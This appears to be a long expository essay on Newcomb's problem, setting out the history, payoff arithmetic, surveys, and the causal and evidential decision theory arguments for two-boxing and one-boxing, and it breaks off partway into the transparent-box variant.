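# Newcomb's Problem: Causal and Evidential Decision Theory

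## The problem and the two principles that conflict

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Some time earlier, a predictor with an excellent record had forecast the agent's choice. The predictor put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

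The case matters because two respectable principles of rational choice lead to opposite choices. Under the dominance principle, an agent should choose an option that is better than its rivals in every possible state of the world, which here means two-boxing. Under the principle of maximizing expected value, an agent should choose the act whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by their probabilities. If those probabilities are conditional on the act, the agent should one-box.

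### From Newcomb to Nozick

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle in 1960 and never published it. Wolpert and Benford recount some of the history in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010). Gregory Benford had written papers with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him. According to their paper, Newcomb invented it to test his own ideas and said he would take only the opaque box, because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

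The philosopher Robert Nozick heard the problem at a cocktail party in 1963 from Martin Kruskal, a Princeton mathematician and friend of Newcomb's. Nozick later called it the most consequential party he had attended, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). He wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then, in 1969, published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which began the literature on the problem. The problem reached a wider public in July 1973, when Martin Gardner described it in his *Scientific American* column. So many readers wrote in that Gardner asked Nozick to go through the letters, and Nozick's reply makes up most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974).

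### The two arguments in numbers

There are two possible acts and two possible forecasts, so there are four possible payoffs.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing (million in the opaque box) | Predictor forecast two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument compares one-boxing and two-boxing separately for each possible content of the opaque box. If the box contains the million, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in either case, so the agent does not need to know which case is actual.

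Someone who accepts the dominance argument fully expects the predictor to have foreseen that they would take both boxes, and so expects to get only $1,000, but still thinks that taking both is the better choice. Many of Gardner's correspondents mistook this reasoning for a plan to outwit the predictor, and Nozick corrected them.

The expected-value argument starts from the predictor's accuracy. Let R be the probability that the forecast is correct, and let it be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. An agent who one-boxes gets the million with probability R and nothing otherwise. An agent who two-boxes gets $1,000 with probability R and $1,001,000 if the predictor has slipped. The conditional expected values are:

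- One-boxing: 1,000,000 × R + 0 × (1 − R) = 1,000,000R
- Two-boxing: 1,000 × R + 1,001,000 × (1 − R) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R

The two values are equal when 2,000,000R = 1,001,000, that is, when R = 0.5005. Above that figure, one-boxing has the higher value, so the conflict arises with any predictor who beats chance by more than a twentieth of a percentage point. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright use a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, which makes one-boxing worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. With a predictor no better than a coin toss, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, in agreement with dominance.

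In evidential decision theory (EDT), these conditional probabilities are the right weights because the resulting expected value measures how good the news of each act would be. In causal decision theory (CDT), an act is evaluated only by what it can be expected to cause, so anything it merely indicates is left out.

### What the problem stipulates

Much of the early correspondence tried to escape the dilemma by changing the story, so the conditions need to be stated carefully. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets them out at length. The predictor fills the boxes, and nobody can alter them afterwards. The agent begins deliberating only after the boxes are filled, with ample time and freedom to abandon any earlier opinion. This order matters because earlier deliberation might influence the prediction, and CDT too would then have a reason to favour becoming a one-boxer.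 The agent cares only about the money and plays only once, so there is no reason to build a reputation for later rounds. Nozick also ruled out gaining from a coin toss by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose at random.

The accuracy figure is ambiguous, a point Neal credits to the philosopher Isaac Levi. "Right 90 percent of the time" could mean right about 90 percent of all players. If nine players in ten take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everybody is right 90 percent of the time, yet every one-boxer opens an empty box. The argument for one-boxing requires the stronger assumption that the forecast is probably correct given that the agent one-boxes, and probably correct given that the agent two-boxes.

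Nozick set aside backward causation, the idea that a choice could cause an earlier event. Leslie (1991) observed that if one-boxing were known to cause the predictor to have forecast it, there would be no paradox, because the agent would be choosing between a million and a thousand. Some philosophers have argued that a perfect predictor would amount to the future causing the past. Wolpert and Benford reply that Nozick required only high accuracy, not certainty, so this argument doesn't apply. Newcomb challenged believers in backward causation with a version in which the predictor writes down an integer and the million is paid only if the integer is prime. He asked how a choice made today could make a number prime. Nozick thought believers could answer that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote, without changing whether any given number is prime.

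Several of Gardner's readers thought the problem contradicts itself by offering a choice to someone whose decision is all but certain in advance. Nozick found this objection hard to support, because the predictor foresees a choice. Someone who can tell that a colleague will refuse a second drink has not made the colleague refuse it. Predictability also does not entail determinism, the doctrine that earlier causes fix every event. The converse fails too, since events might follow laws that no procedure could compute. Philosophers still dispute whether determinism excludes free will, and Nozick complained that nobody had satisfactorily explained what a free act would be beyond its being uncaused. The problem needs only a modest sense of freedom, in which the agent can weigh the reasons, can take either one box or two, and will do whichever the deliberation supports.

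In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), J. L. Mackie held that no conceivable situation fits everything that a reader naturally takes the problem's description to mean. Part of his worry was that if an agent's existing character already determines the choice, there is no point in asking what the agent should do. He softened this for cases where character does not rigidly determine the choice, that is, where the predictor is fallible. That concession weakens his objection considerably, because the two principles already conflict at a predictive accuracy of 0.5005. Neal argues that present-day statistical methods could supply a good enough predictor. José Luis Bermúdez raises a different doubt, about whether any ideally rational agent could come to hold the conditional probabilities that the problem requires. Spencer, reviewing *Newcomb's Problem*, the 2018 essay collection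 to which Bermúdez contributed, notes that the other contributors argue or assume that such problems are possible.

### The same structure without a strange predictor

One-boxers among Gardner's readers objected that the dominance argument fails because the prediction is not probabilistically independent of the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a simple example of dominance reasoning going wrong. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she had better not study. Her reasoning is bad because studying raises her chance of passing. Dominance seems trustworthy only when the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts.

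Schmidtz and Wright show that whether one option appears to dominate depends on the choice of states. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first and $0 in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second. Neither option is better in both states.

Nozick had stated this restriction on dominance in 1969, and he rejected it because of a medical case. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and any child of S will have it. T did not have the disease. The gene for it also gives people a tendency towards the scholarly life. The man must now choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the disease. Choosing the academic life would be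 evidence that S is his father, but Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball. The choice affects what the man, or anyone else, should believe about his parentage, but his parentage was settled before he was born. Nozick concluded that dominance is disqualified only if the act influences the state, and that probabilistic dependence is not enough.

A more familiar version replaces the scholar with a smoker. Schmidtz and Wright discuss the hypothesis, named after the statistician R. A. Fisher, that a defective gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. If good health replaces the million and the pleasure of smoking replaces the thousand, the payoff table is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Under this hypothesis, smoking is evidence of having the gene, but abstaining protects nobody from cancer. The hypothesis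 is false, and Schmidtz and Wright add that anyone merely unsure about the causal facts would have good reason not to smoke.

Given these cases, one-boxers must explain why they would abandon dominance for the boxes but keep it for the gene. The cases do not prove that two-boxing is right, as Nozick recognized. Whatever makes one case hard and the other easy might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers the parallel must also explain why one is clearer. Nozick also conceded a flaw in his own example. If the man already prefers the academic life, that preference seems to reveal the tendency just as well as the choice would, so choosing baseball would do little to improve the outlook.

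David Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prisoner's dilemma, the most studied case in game theory, is a version of Newcomb's problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people choose separately. Each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. In Lewis's version, each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand. Each prisoner's four possible payoffs are then exactly those in Newcomb's table. Lewis went on to remove, one at a time, the features that seem to distinguish the two problems.

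1. In both problems the agent is offered $1,000 and may also receive $1,000,000, and nothing the agent now does affects whether the million comes. In Newcomb's problem it comes if and only if the predictor forecasts that the agent will leave the thousand.
2. The forecast need not come before the choice. An early date is only a convenient way of guaranteeing that the choice cannot affect the forecast.
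3. Nobody need actually make a forecast. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose outcome could support one.
4. Simulation is such a process. Put a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament, and see whether the replica takes its thousand.
5. The replica may be a poor one. If the small prize is worth a fraction r of the large one, the two principles conflict as soon as the agent's average credence (degree of belief) that the replica will match the agent's choice exceeds (1 + r)/2. With a thousand and a million, that is 0.5005.
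6. The replica nearest to hand is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner. The million then comes if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand, and this is the prisoner's dilemma.

Lewis concluded that people who cooperate with a like-minded partner because the partner will probably cooperate too hold the same view as one-boxers. He himself would have taken the thousand in both problems, however alike the two players were. He aimed the argument at those who refuse to trust any intuition about a story as outlandish as Newcomb's, since prisoner's dilemmas are, he wrote, "deplorably common in real life".

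The argument depends most on its last two steps. Lewis granted that if the prisoners are too unlike each other, or choose too nearly at random, the conflict disappears and both principles recommend taking the thousand. So the structure is common only if real people often see their own choice as evidence of what somebody else will do. Bermúdez examined the real-life candidates and found no genuine Newcomb problems, but the *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes realistic versions as plentiful.

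### How people divide

Nozick put the problem to friends and students. He reported that nearly all of them found the answer obvious but split almost evenly over what it was, and that many on each side thought the other half was "just being silly".

The best figures for professional philosophers come from a survey conducted in late 2020 and reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023). Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, most of them in English-speaking countries, 1,785 completed the questionnaire. Among those who answered on Newcomb's problem, 39.0 percent accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2 percent accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.2 percent gave some other answer, such as being undecided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online breakdown of the same data by field, shows a much larger gap among decision theorists, of whom 73 percent took two boxes and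 21 percent one. That group had 48 members, so about 35 people took two boxes and 10 took one.

Outside philosophy, by contrast, most respondents have usually favored taking one box. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 were for one box and 37 for both, while the rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the problem. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives a fuller count of the magazine's mail, with 483 of 652 readers, or 74 percent, for one box. It also describes two small controlled studies. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larson found 17 one-boxers among 19 participants. Shafir and Tversky suspected that one-boxers were imagining some backward influence, so in their 1992 study the predictor was a computer program that used a database of earlier choices. Of their 40 participants, 65 percent still took one box.

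*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two new experiments that produced opposite majorities. Participants read about a game show on which they could take or refuse $1,000. A machine that had never been wrong had already sent $1,000,000 to their bank account if it had predicted that they would refuse. In the first experiment, 84.8 percent of 99 people refused the $1,000, which is one-boxing, compared with only 33.7 percent of 92 people in the second.

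The second version differed from the first in three ways. It added a sentence explaining that the machine bases its forecast on information it collects about contestants before they arrive. It tested comprehension with four questions instead of two, and the extra questions asked about payoffs when the machine is wrong. The researchers also recruited through a different website. They suspect that the extra questions caused most of the change in results. Readers who have just calculated the payoffs for a wrong forecast can see that the money is there or not there whatever they choose. The suspicion is plausible, especially as most of Shafir and Tversky's participants one-boxed even though they were told about an ordinary method of prediction. But the researchers made all three changes at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

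The exclusions are a further reason for caution. The researchers dropped 244 of 343 participants from the first experiment and 228 of 320 from the second, mostly for failing checks on attention or comprehension, and those who remain may not resemble the public. When asked to imagine waking with no memory of their decision, 56 of the 61 remaining two-boxers in the second experiment said they would prefer to learn they had taken the thousand. Causal theorists, by contrast, usually say they would be glad to learn they had one-boxed, even though they think it the wrong choice.

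In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) used small amounts of real money, with $1 in the sure box and $3 or nothing in the other. They told some participants that an AI system had forecast their choice, and others that a random device had filled the box. In their first study, 41 percent one-boxed under the supposed forecast and 26 percent under the random device. In a larger second study, the figures were 42 to 45 percent and 15 percent. Participants' beliefs about free will were not associated with their choice.

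In the random condition, many people left the sure dollar even though no principle recommends doing so. Some one-boxing in any survey is presumably confusion of this kind. The rest does not look like careful evidential calculation either. By Lewis's formula, evidential reasoning favors one-boxing at these stakes only if the forecast's accuracy is above two thirds, but participants in the second study who faced the supposed forecast put its accuracy at about 62 percent on average.

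Headcounts like these do not show which answer is right. Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat their own survey as a guide to the truth because, they say, it is unclear whether philosophy converges on the truth. The lopsided vote among decision theorists might reflect expertise, or it might reflect who enters the field and what they learn there, and we cannot tell which from 48 answers. It is often doubtful that lay respondents are answering Nozick's question. Someone who tacitly assumes that refusing the thousand helps to bring the million is right to refuse it, by either principle, but has solved a different problem. So has someone who takes both boxes in the hope of fooling the predictor. Nozick wanted his correspondents to explain why one of two powerful arguments is defective, and he remarked that those who favoured taking both boxes had made almost no attempt to do so.

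## The case for taking both boxes

### Stalnaker's change to expected utility

Causal decision theorists say the expected-value argument for one-boxing uses the wrong probabilities. The argument weights each possible state of the world S by P(S | A), the agent's credence in S conditional on doing act A. Stalnaker (1980) proposed using P(A > S) instead, the agent's credence that S would obtain if the agent did A. He made the proposal in *Letter to David Lewis*, written on 21 May 1972, just after he discovered Nozick's puzzle.

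The two probabilities differ when an act is evidence for a state it does nothing to bring about. In Newcomb's problem, P(million | one-boxing) is high because one-boxing is a sign that the predictor forecast it. But the credence that the million would be there if one took only the opaque box is just the credence that it is there already. Stalnaker thought that "only an ostrich" would count the evidence as a reason to act. He granted that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet against finding the million, and that had they one-boxed, they should have bet on finding it. He saw no reason for regret, since a different choice would have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the box.

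The proposal also covers agents who are unsure whether a correlation is causal. Stalnaker imagined a smoker who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. This smoker should ask how likely he would be to get cancer if he smoked. The direct effect then counts against smoking in proportion to his credence in it, while the shared gene does not count against smoking.

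Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a discussion paper whose final version appeared in 1978, developed the idea and gave the rival quantities their usual names:

- V(A), the news value of A, is the sum over states of P(S | A) × the value of doing A in S.
- U(A), the causal expected utility of A, is the sum over states of P(A > S) × the value of doing A in S.

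Let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. The choice does not affect the contents, so p is also the agent's credence that the million would be there if the agent took one box, and likewise if the agent took both.

- U(one-boxing) = 1,000,000p
- U(two-boxing) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. The predictor's accuracy affects how much money the agent should expect to find, but not this difference.

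The philosopher James Joyce, who defended causal decision theory in a 1999 book, distinguishes an act's auspiciousness from its efficacy. An auspicious act is a good sign, and an efficacious act helps to bring about what the agent wants. The two often go together, as when a student studies for an exam (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). One-boxing is more auspicious than two-boxing but less efficacious, and causal theorists hold that efficacy is what matters in a choice.

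### Lewis's formula and its relatives

Lewis, in a 1981 paper reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, expressed the theory without putting counterfactuals into the formula. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. Lewis's formula is:

U(A) = sum over all K of P(K) × V(A and K)

Two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. Under one, the opaque box holds the million whatever the agent does, and under the other, it is empty whatever the agent does. V can be calculated from the same hypotheses as U, and it then differs only in weighting each K by P(K | A) instead of P(K). The table shows the effect for a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time and an agent who starts out thinking the box equally likely to be full or empty.

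| | Weights conditional on the act (V) | Unconditional weights (U) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000 |
| Two-boxing | 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000 | 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000 |

Lewis used unconditional weights because the agent has no influence over which dependency hypothesis is true. Each hypothesis already includes everything about what the agent can and cannot affect. Giving the "full box" hypothesis more weight when evaluating one-boxing would treat the full box as a benefit of one-boxing, even though one-boxing does nothing to fill it.

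Lewis summed up the evidential rule as "You make the news, so make the news you like best". He objected that seeking good news can interfere with seeking good results. In his general case, an agent can take a small good worth g and may also suffer an evil of size e that the agent cannot control at all. The evidential rule tells the agent to decline the good whenever taking it is evidence that raises the probability of the evil by more than g/e. Lewis therefore thought that even a weak correlation is enough to show the fault in EDT if the good is small enough, so the example doesn't need a nearly infallible predictor.

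Causal theories differ in how much they assume about what would happen under each act, as Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Stalnaker's formula works only if there is always a fact about which outcome an act would produce. Suppose someone asks $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, so the bet has a U of zero and looks no worse than refusing. Lewis avoided this result by letting K specify the chances that each act would give to the possible outcomes.

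Brian Skyrms used the same formula as Lewis but defined K as a full specification of the causally relevant factors the agent cannot influence, because he found ordinary counterfactuals too ambiguous. Howard Sobel and Joyce allowed that even the chances might be indefinite. They used imaging, which shifts the probability of each possible world onto worlds where the agent does A, according to what might happen if A were done in the original world.

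None of these complications arises in Newcomb's problem. The box already holds a definite sum, so every version of causal decision theory gives two-boxing the same $1,000 advantage. The versions can disagree in other cases, and Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, uses one to argue for Sobel's theory over Lewis's, on the ground that Lewis still treats the agent partly as a producer of evidence. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, removed a formal advantage of evidential theory. He proved for Skyrms's version of causal theory that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility as that version defines it. Richard Jeffrey had already done the same for evidential theory.

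### What a better-informed person would advise

These formulas will not persuade a committed one-boxer, who rejects U as a guide to choice. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents an argument that doesn't rely on U. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to get as much money as possible. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. You know this without hearing from her, so it seems you should take both boxes even if you have no such friend.

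Skyrms noticed a related oddity in evidential reasoning. Suppose the prizes are in pounds and the predictor will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless you pay £100,000. Once you know what is in the box, even EDT favours taking both. So an evidentialist who expects to see the contents also expects to two-box and to have been predicted to do so. With a 95 percent accurate predictor, the expected value of looking is £51,000. Paying to stay ignorant and then one-boxing has an expected value of £950,000 less the fee, or £850,000. An evidentialist should therefore pay £100,000 to avoid free information about what is in the box. One-boxers can accept this consequence, but it counts against their view.

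The simplest argument for two-boxing relies on causal dominance, which is Nozick's restriction of dominance to states that the agent cannot influence. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject this principle, although they are two-boxers. In one of their examples, a firefighter has calculated the causal expected utility of entering a building by each of three doors, but has lost the card on which she wrote the results. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that one of the outer doors scored 10 and the other 0, but not which was which. Spencer and Wells say that she should take the middle door, although it does not have the highest score.

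In another case from Spencer and Wells, an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor put $100 in one box if it foresaw that she would take the other, and $50 in each box if it foresaw that she would take the envelope. The boxes always hold $100 between them, so at least one has a U of $50 or more, and the envelope never maximizes U. Yet she should expect whichever box she takes to be empty. Spencer and Wells say she should take the envelope. They then turn both cases into counterexamples to causal dominance.

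In place of dominance, they propose that it is rational to choose the option that would in fact turn out best, provided that the agent can be guided by that fact. The firefighter cannot tell which door would save most people, and the agent facing the boxes cannot tell which one holds more money. An agent in Newcomb's problem, however, knows that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more than the only other option. This seems to me the better way to put the case for two-boxing, because it explains why the friend's advice matters without requiring agents to maximize U in every case.

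### Evidentialists who take both boxes

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT, applied properly, also favours two-boxing. His argument is called the tickle defence, after the "tickle", or urge to smoke, in the smoking case. Suppose the cancer gene causes smoking only by producing a noticeable urge. Someone who feels the urge already has the evidence that the gene is present. Smoking adds no further evidence, so EDT gives no reason to abstain. The urge "screens off" the act from the gene, meaning that once the agent takes the urge into account, the act and the gene are probabilistically independent.

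To apply this to Newcomb's problem, Eells must assume that whatever the predictor detected influences the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that the agent knows those beliefs and desires while deliberating. The agent then has all the relevant evidence about the forecast before choosing, so the agent's credence q that the opaque box contains the million is the same conditional on either act. V(one-boxing) is $1,000,000q and V(two-boxing) is $1,000 more, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

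Lewis accepted that this works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes complete self-knowledge. But he thought a theory of decision should also advise people who fall short of that. Things other than beliefs and desires influence some people's choices, and some cannot tell how strong a desire is until they see themselves act on it. For them the act is still evidence, and EDT can still lead them to refuse a harmless good. Armendt likewise thought the refined evidential theories would match the causal answers exactly only under unreasonably strong assumptions.

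Newcomb's problem itself raises a more direct difficulty, because nothing in the story prevents the predictor from picking up on something that introspection misses. If forecasts are still accurate among people who report exactly the same beliefs and desires, the choice is still evidence about what is in the box. The defence also does not help evidentialists such as Paul Horwich, who think one-boxing is correct. For them, a successful argument that EDT favours two-boxing would count against EDT.

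Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* was the standard statement of evidential theory, proposed a different approach in its 1983 second edition. He asked agents to evaluate their options supposing they had already made a final decision. An act is ratifiable if, supposing one has decided to do it, it still looks at least as good as the alternatives. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* quotes Jeffrey describing this as choosing for the person one expects to be after choosing.

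Suppose the predictor is 90 percent accurate and you have decided to one-box. Your credence that the million is there is now 0.9. One-boxing is worth $900,000, but switching to both boxes would be worth $901,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If you have decided to two-box, your credence is 0.1. Taking both boxes is worth $101,000 and switching to one would be worth $100,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

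The ratifiability test assumes that there is a gap between deciding and acting, and that the predictor forecasts the decision rather than the act. If the predictor foresees the final act, including any last-minute change of mind, then switching would be evidence about what is in the box, and the calculation above fails. Ratifiability therefore faces much the same difficulty as the tickle defence.

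In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Simon Huttegger modelled deliberation as a process in which agents keep revising their credences about what they will do. Given suitable assumptions about how deliberation proceeds, the evidential verdict can converge on the causal one. The reconciliation is limited, because an agent who has to choose while the act and the forecast are still correlated has an evidential reason to take one box.

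### When the advice changes during deliberation

In Newcomb's problem, causal reasoning gives the same advice however confident agents are about what they will do. In other problems with predictors, the advice can change with that confidence. The best-known example is Death in Damascus, in which a man meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting as planned. Gibbard and Harper discussed the case in 1978, but according to *Death in Damascus*, an online note that reproduces their passage, it is missing from the freely available draft. The story is older, and Somerset Maugham had used it in a play.

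In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death fills in his appointment book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions. The man dies only if the book lists the city he is in. If the man is confident that he will go to Aleppo, he should expect Death to be there, so staying in Damascus has the higher U. If he is confident that he will stay, fleeing has the higher U. Whichever act he settles on, causal reasoning favours the other, so neither act is ratifiable.

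In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe a version in which the agent values survival at $1,000, fleeing costs $1 and Death predicts perfectly. An agent who is 90 percent sure of staying assigns a U of 100 to staying and 899 to fleeing. CDT does not therefore require this agent to flee. Joyce (2012) argued that agents should not act on their credences until they have taken account of all the evidence that deliberation provides. A rational agent who discovers that fleeing looks better has reason to expect to flee. That makes it more likely that Death is in Aleppo, so fleeing looks worse. The agent should repeat the calculation until the credences stop changing, at 0.5005 for staying and 0.4995 for fleeing, where both acts have a U of 499.5.

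On Joyce's view, either act is then permissible. CDT no longer seems to condemn whatever the agent does, and the theory is not to blame for the agent's death, since a perfect predictor will be in whichever city the agent chooses. But this remedy does not account for the value of randomizing. Soares and Levinstein draw on a case by Arif Ahmed in which the agent can use a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, which would raise the chance of survival from zero to one half. At the settled credences, however, the causal agent already gives each city about an even chance of being safe. Letting the coin decide therefore has the same U as choosing either city, 499.5, so the agent will refuse to pay even a cent for it.

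Andy Egan raised a related objection in 2007 with a case that Fusco discusses. Mary is considering shooting a dictator, but wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A brain lesion that makes people inclined to murder also spoils their aim. She currently thinks she probably won't shoot and that her aim is good, so shooting has a high U. But deciding to shoot would be evidence that she has the lesion and would miss. Egan concluded that she should not shoot, and that agents should use the causal beliefs they would have after learning what they had done.

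Fusco shows that Egan's correction, though natural, turns U back into V, which favours one-boxing. On the logic of counterfactuals that Gibbard and Harper accepted, if A is done, then "if A were done, S would obtain" is true exactly when S is true. So the credence in that counterfactual, conditional on A, is P(S | A). Egan thought two-boxing correct, so he could not accept this result. Causal theorists can reply that Egan is repeating a mistake they had already rejected in Newcomb's problem, but they still need to explain why agents should ignore beliefs they can foresee having.

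In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described a version of the problem in which causal decision theorists lose money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. She and the buyer both know that her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

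The seller cannot have predicted that the buyer would take both boxes, so the buyer's credences that she predicted box 1 and that she predicted box 2 add up to at most 1. At least one of these credences is therefore no higher than one half. In the buyer's view, the corresponding box has at least an even chance of containing $3, so it is worth at least $1.50 and costs only $1. A causal decision theorist will therefore buy a box. But a box that someone buys contains $3 only when the seller was wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. The box is worth 75 cents on average, so the buyer loses an average of 25 cents.

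Joyce's reply helps much less here than in Damascus. As the buyer becomes more inclined towards one box, the other looks better, and by symmetry deliberation settles where the buyer is equally likely to choose either box. At that point each box still appears to be worth at least $1.50. Refusing to buy never looks better than buying, because at every stage at least one box seems to offer a profit of 50 cents or more. A buyer who chose by tossing an unpredictable coin really could make that profit, but the seller would then be less accurate than the case stipulates.

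Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second stage that turns the average loss into a certain one. The day before the sale, after the prediction has been made, the seller offers to cancel the sale for a fee of less than 25 cents. A buyer who follows causal decision theory and expects to buy a box the next day will pay the fee, although refusing both offers would cost nothing.

A causal theorist can insist that the buyer is choosing sensibly at each stage in an unfavourable situation. I find that hard to believe when the buyer can see the loss coming and is free to walk away. The offer has the same structure as Spencer and Wells's boxes and envelope, with refusal replacing the envelope, so their response can be given here too. They reject the rule of always maximizing U but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the agent knows which option pays more.

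## The case for taking one box

### Choosing the news

In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey built evidential decision theory on a single ranking of propositions, ordered by how welcome the news of their truth would be. The ranking includes propositions about the agent's own acts. Jeffrey thought acts need no separate scale because a person deciding between two acts determines which news will be true. Preferring to do an act is therefore the same as preferring to learn that one will do it.

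Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* gives an example in which what an act is evidence for seems to differ from what it causes. Learning that you own a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. An evidentialist can answer that shoppers usually know their bank balance, so they learn nothing new about it from the purchase. In Newcomb's problem, nothing the agent knows cancels the evidence in this way, and one-boxing remains the better news. Jeffrey later resisted this verdict and tried to avoid it with his ratifiability test. Other evidentialists, especially Arif Ahmed, have embraced it.

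### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The one-boxers' best-known argument is about money. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, put it in four steps:

1. One-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone facing the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

One-boxers argue that taking one box is rational because it has the higher average return. Causal theorists accept that the average is higher but deny that this makes one-boxing the better choice. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), observes that this "average return" is simply news value, so a one-boxer who assumes that rational people maximize it has assumed the conclusion. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which is that one-boxers end up richer because they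 chose well.

Gibbard and Harper explained differently why one-boxers end up richer, and Lewis endorsed their explanation in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). On their account, the predictor rewards irrationality in advance. Two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. The two groups faced boxes with different contents, so their winnings don't measure how well they chose.

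Wells illustrates the point with a game in which an observer fills the opaque box for players with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people happen to favour one-boxing, one-boxers will be richer, but they will still have given up $1,000 each time. Now suppose Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan to look for a neural property common among one-boxers. Wells says this property plays the same role as blue eyes. An evidentialist will insist on one difference. Players know their eye colour, so even under EDT they should take both boxes in the first game, but they do not know what the scan found.

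Lewis did not expect his reply to convert anybody, and he called the result a standoff. He asked whether a predictor could instead leave the million only for people who make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. This is contradictory, because if one-boxing were the irrational choice, it would also be a sign of the million, which would make it rational according to EDT. The same contradiction arises if two-boxing is the irrational choice. Evidentialists can therefore never foresee that the choice they regard as irrational will be the one that pays, and they can consistently reject the excuse that irrationality was rewarded when anyone else offers it.

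Two-boxers often defend their smaller winnings by saying that they never had an opportunity to win the million. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges this defence by comparing it with Frankfurt cases, in which an agent does something unprompted while a hidden bystander stands ready to force the same act if the agent wavers. Many philosophers say that this agent could not have done otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this description cannot also use the two-boxers' defence. Causal theorists who reject the description can keep the defence.

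### When both boxes are transparent

Gibbard and Harper also tested the argument on a version in which the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor put the million in the first box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

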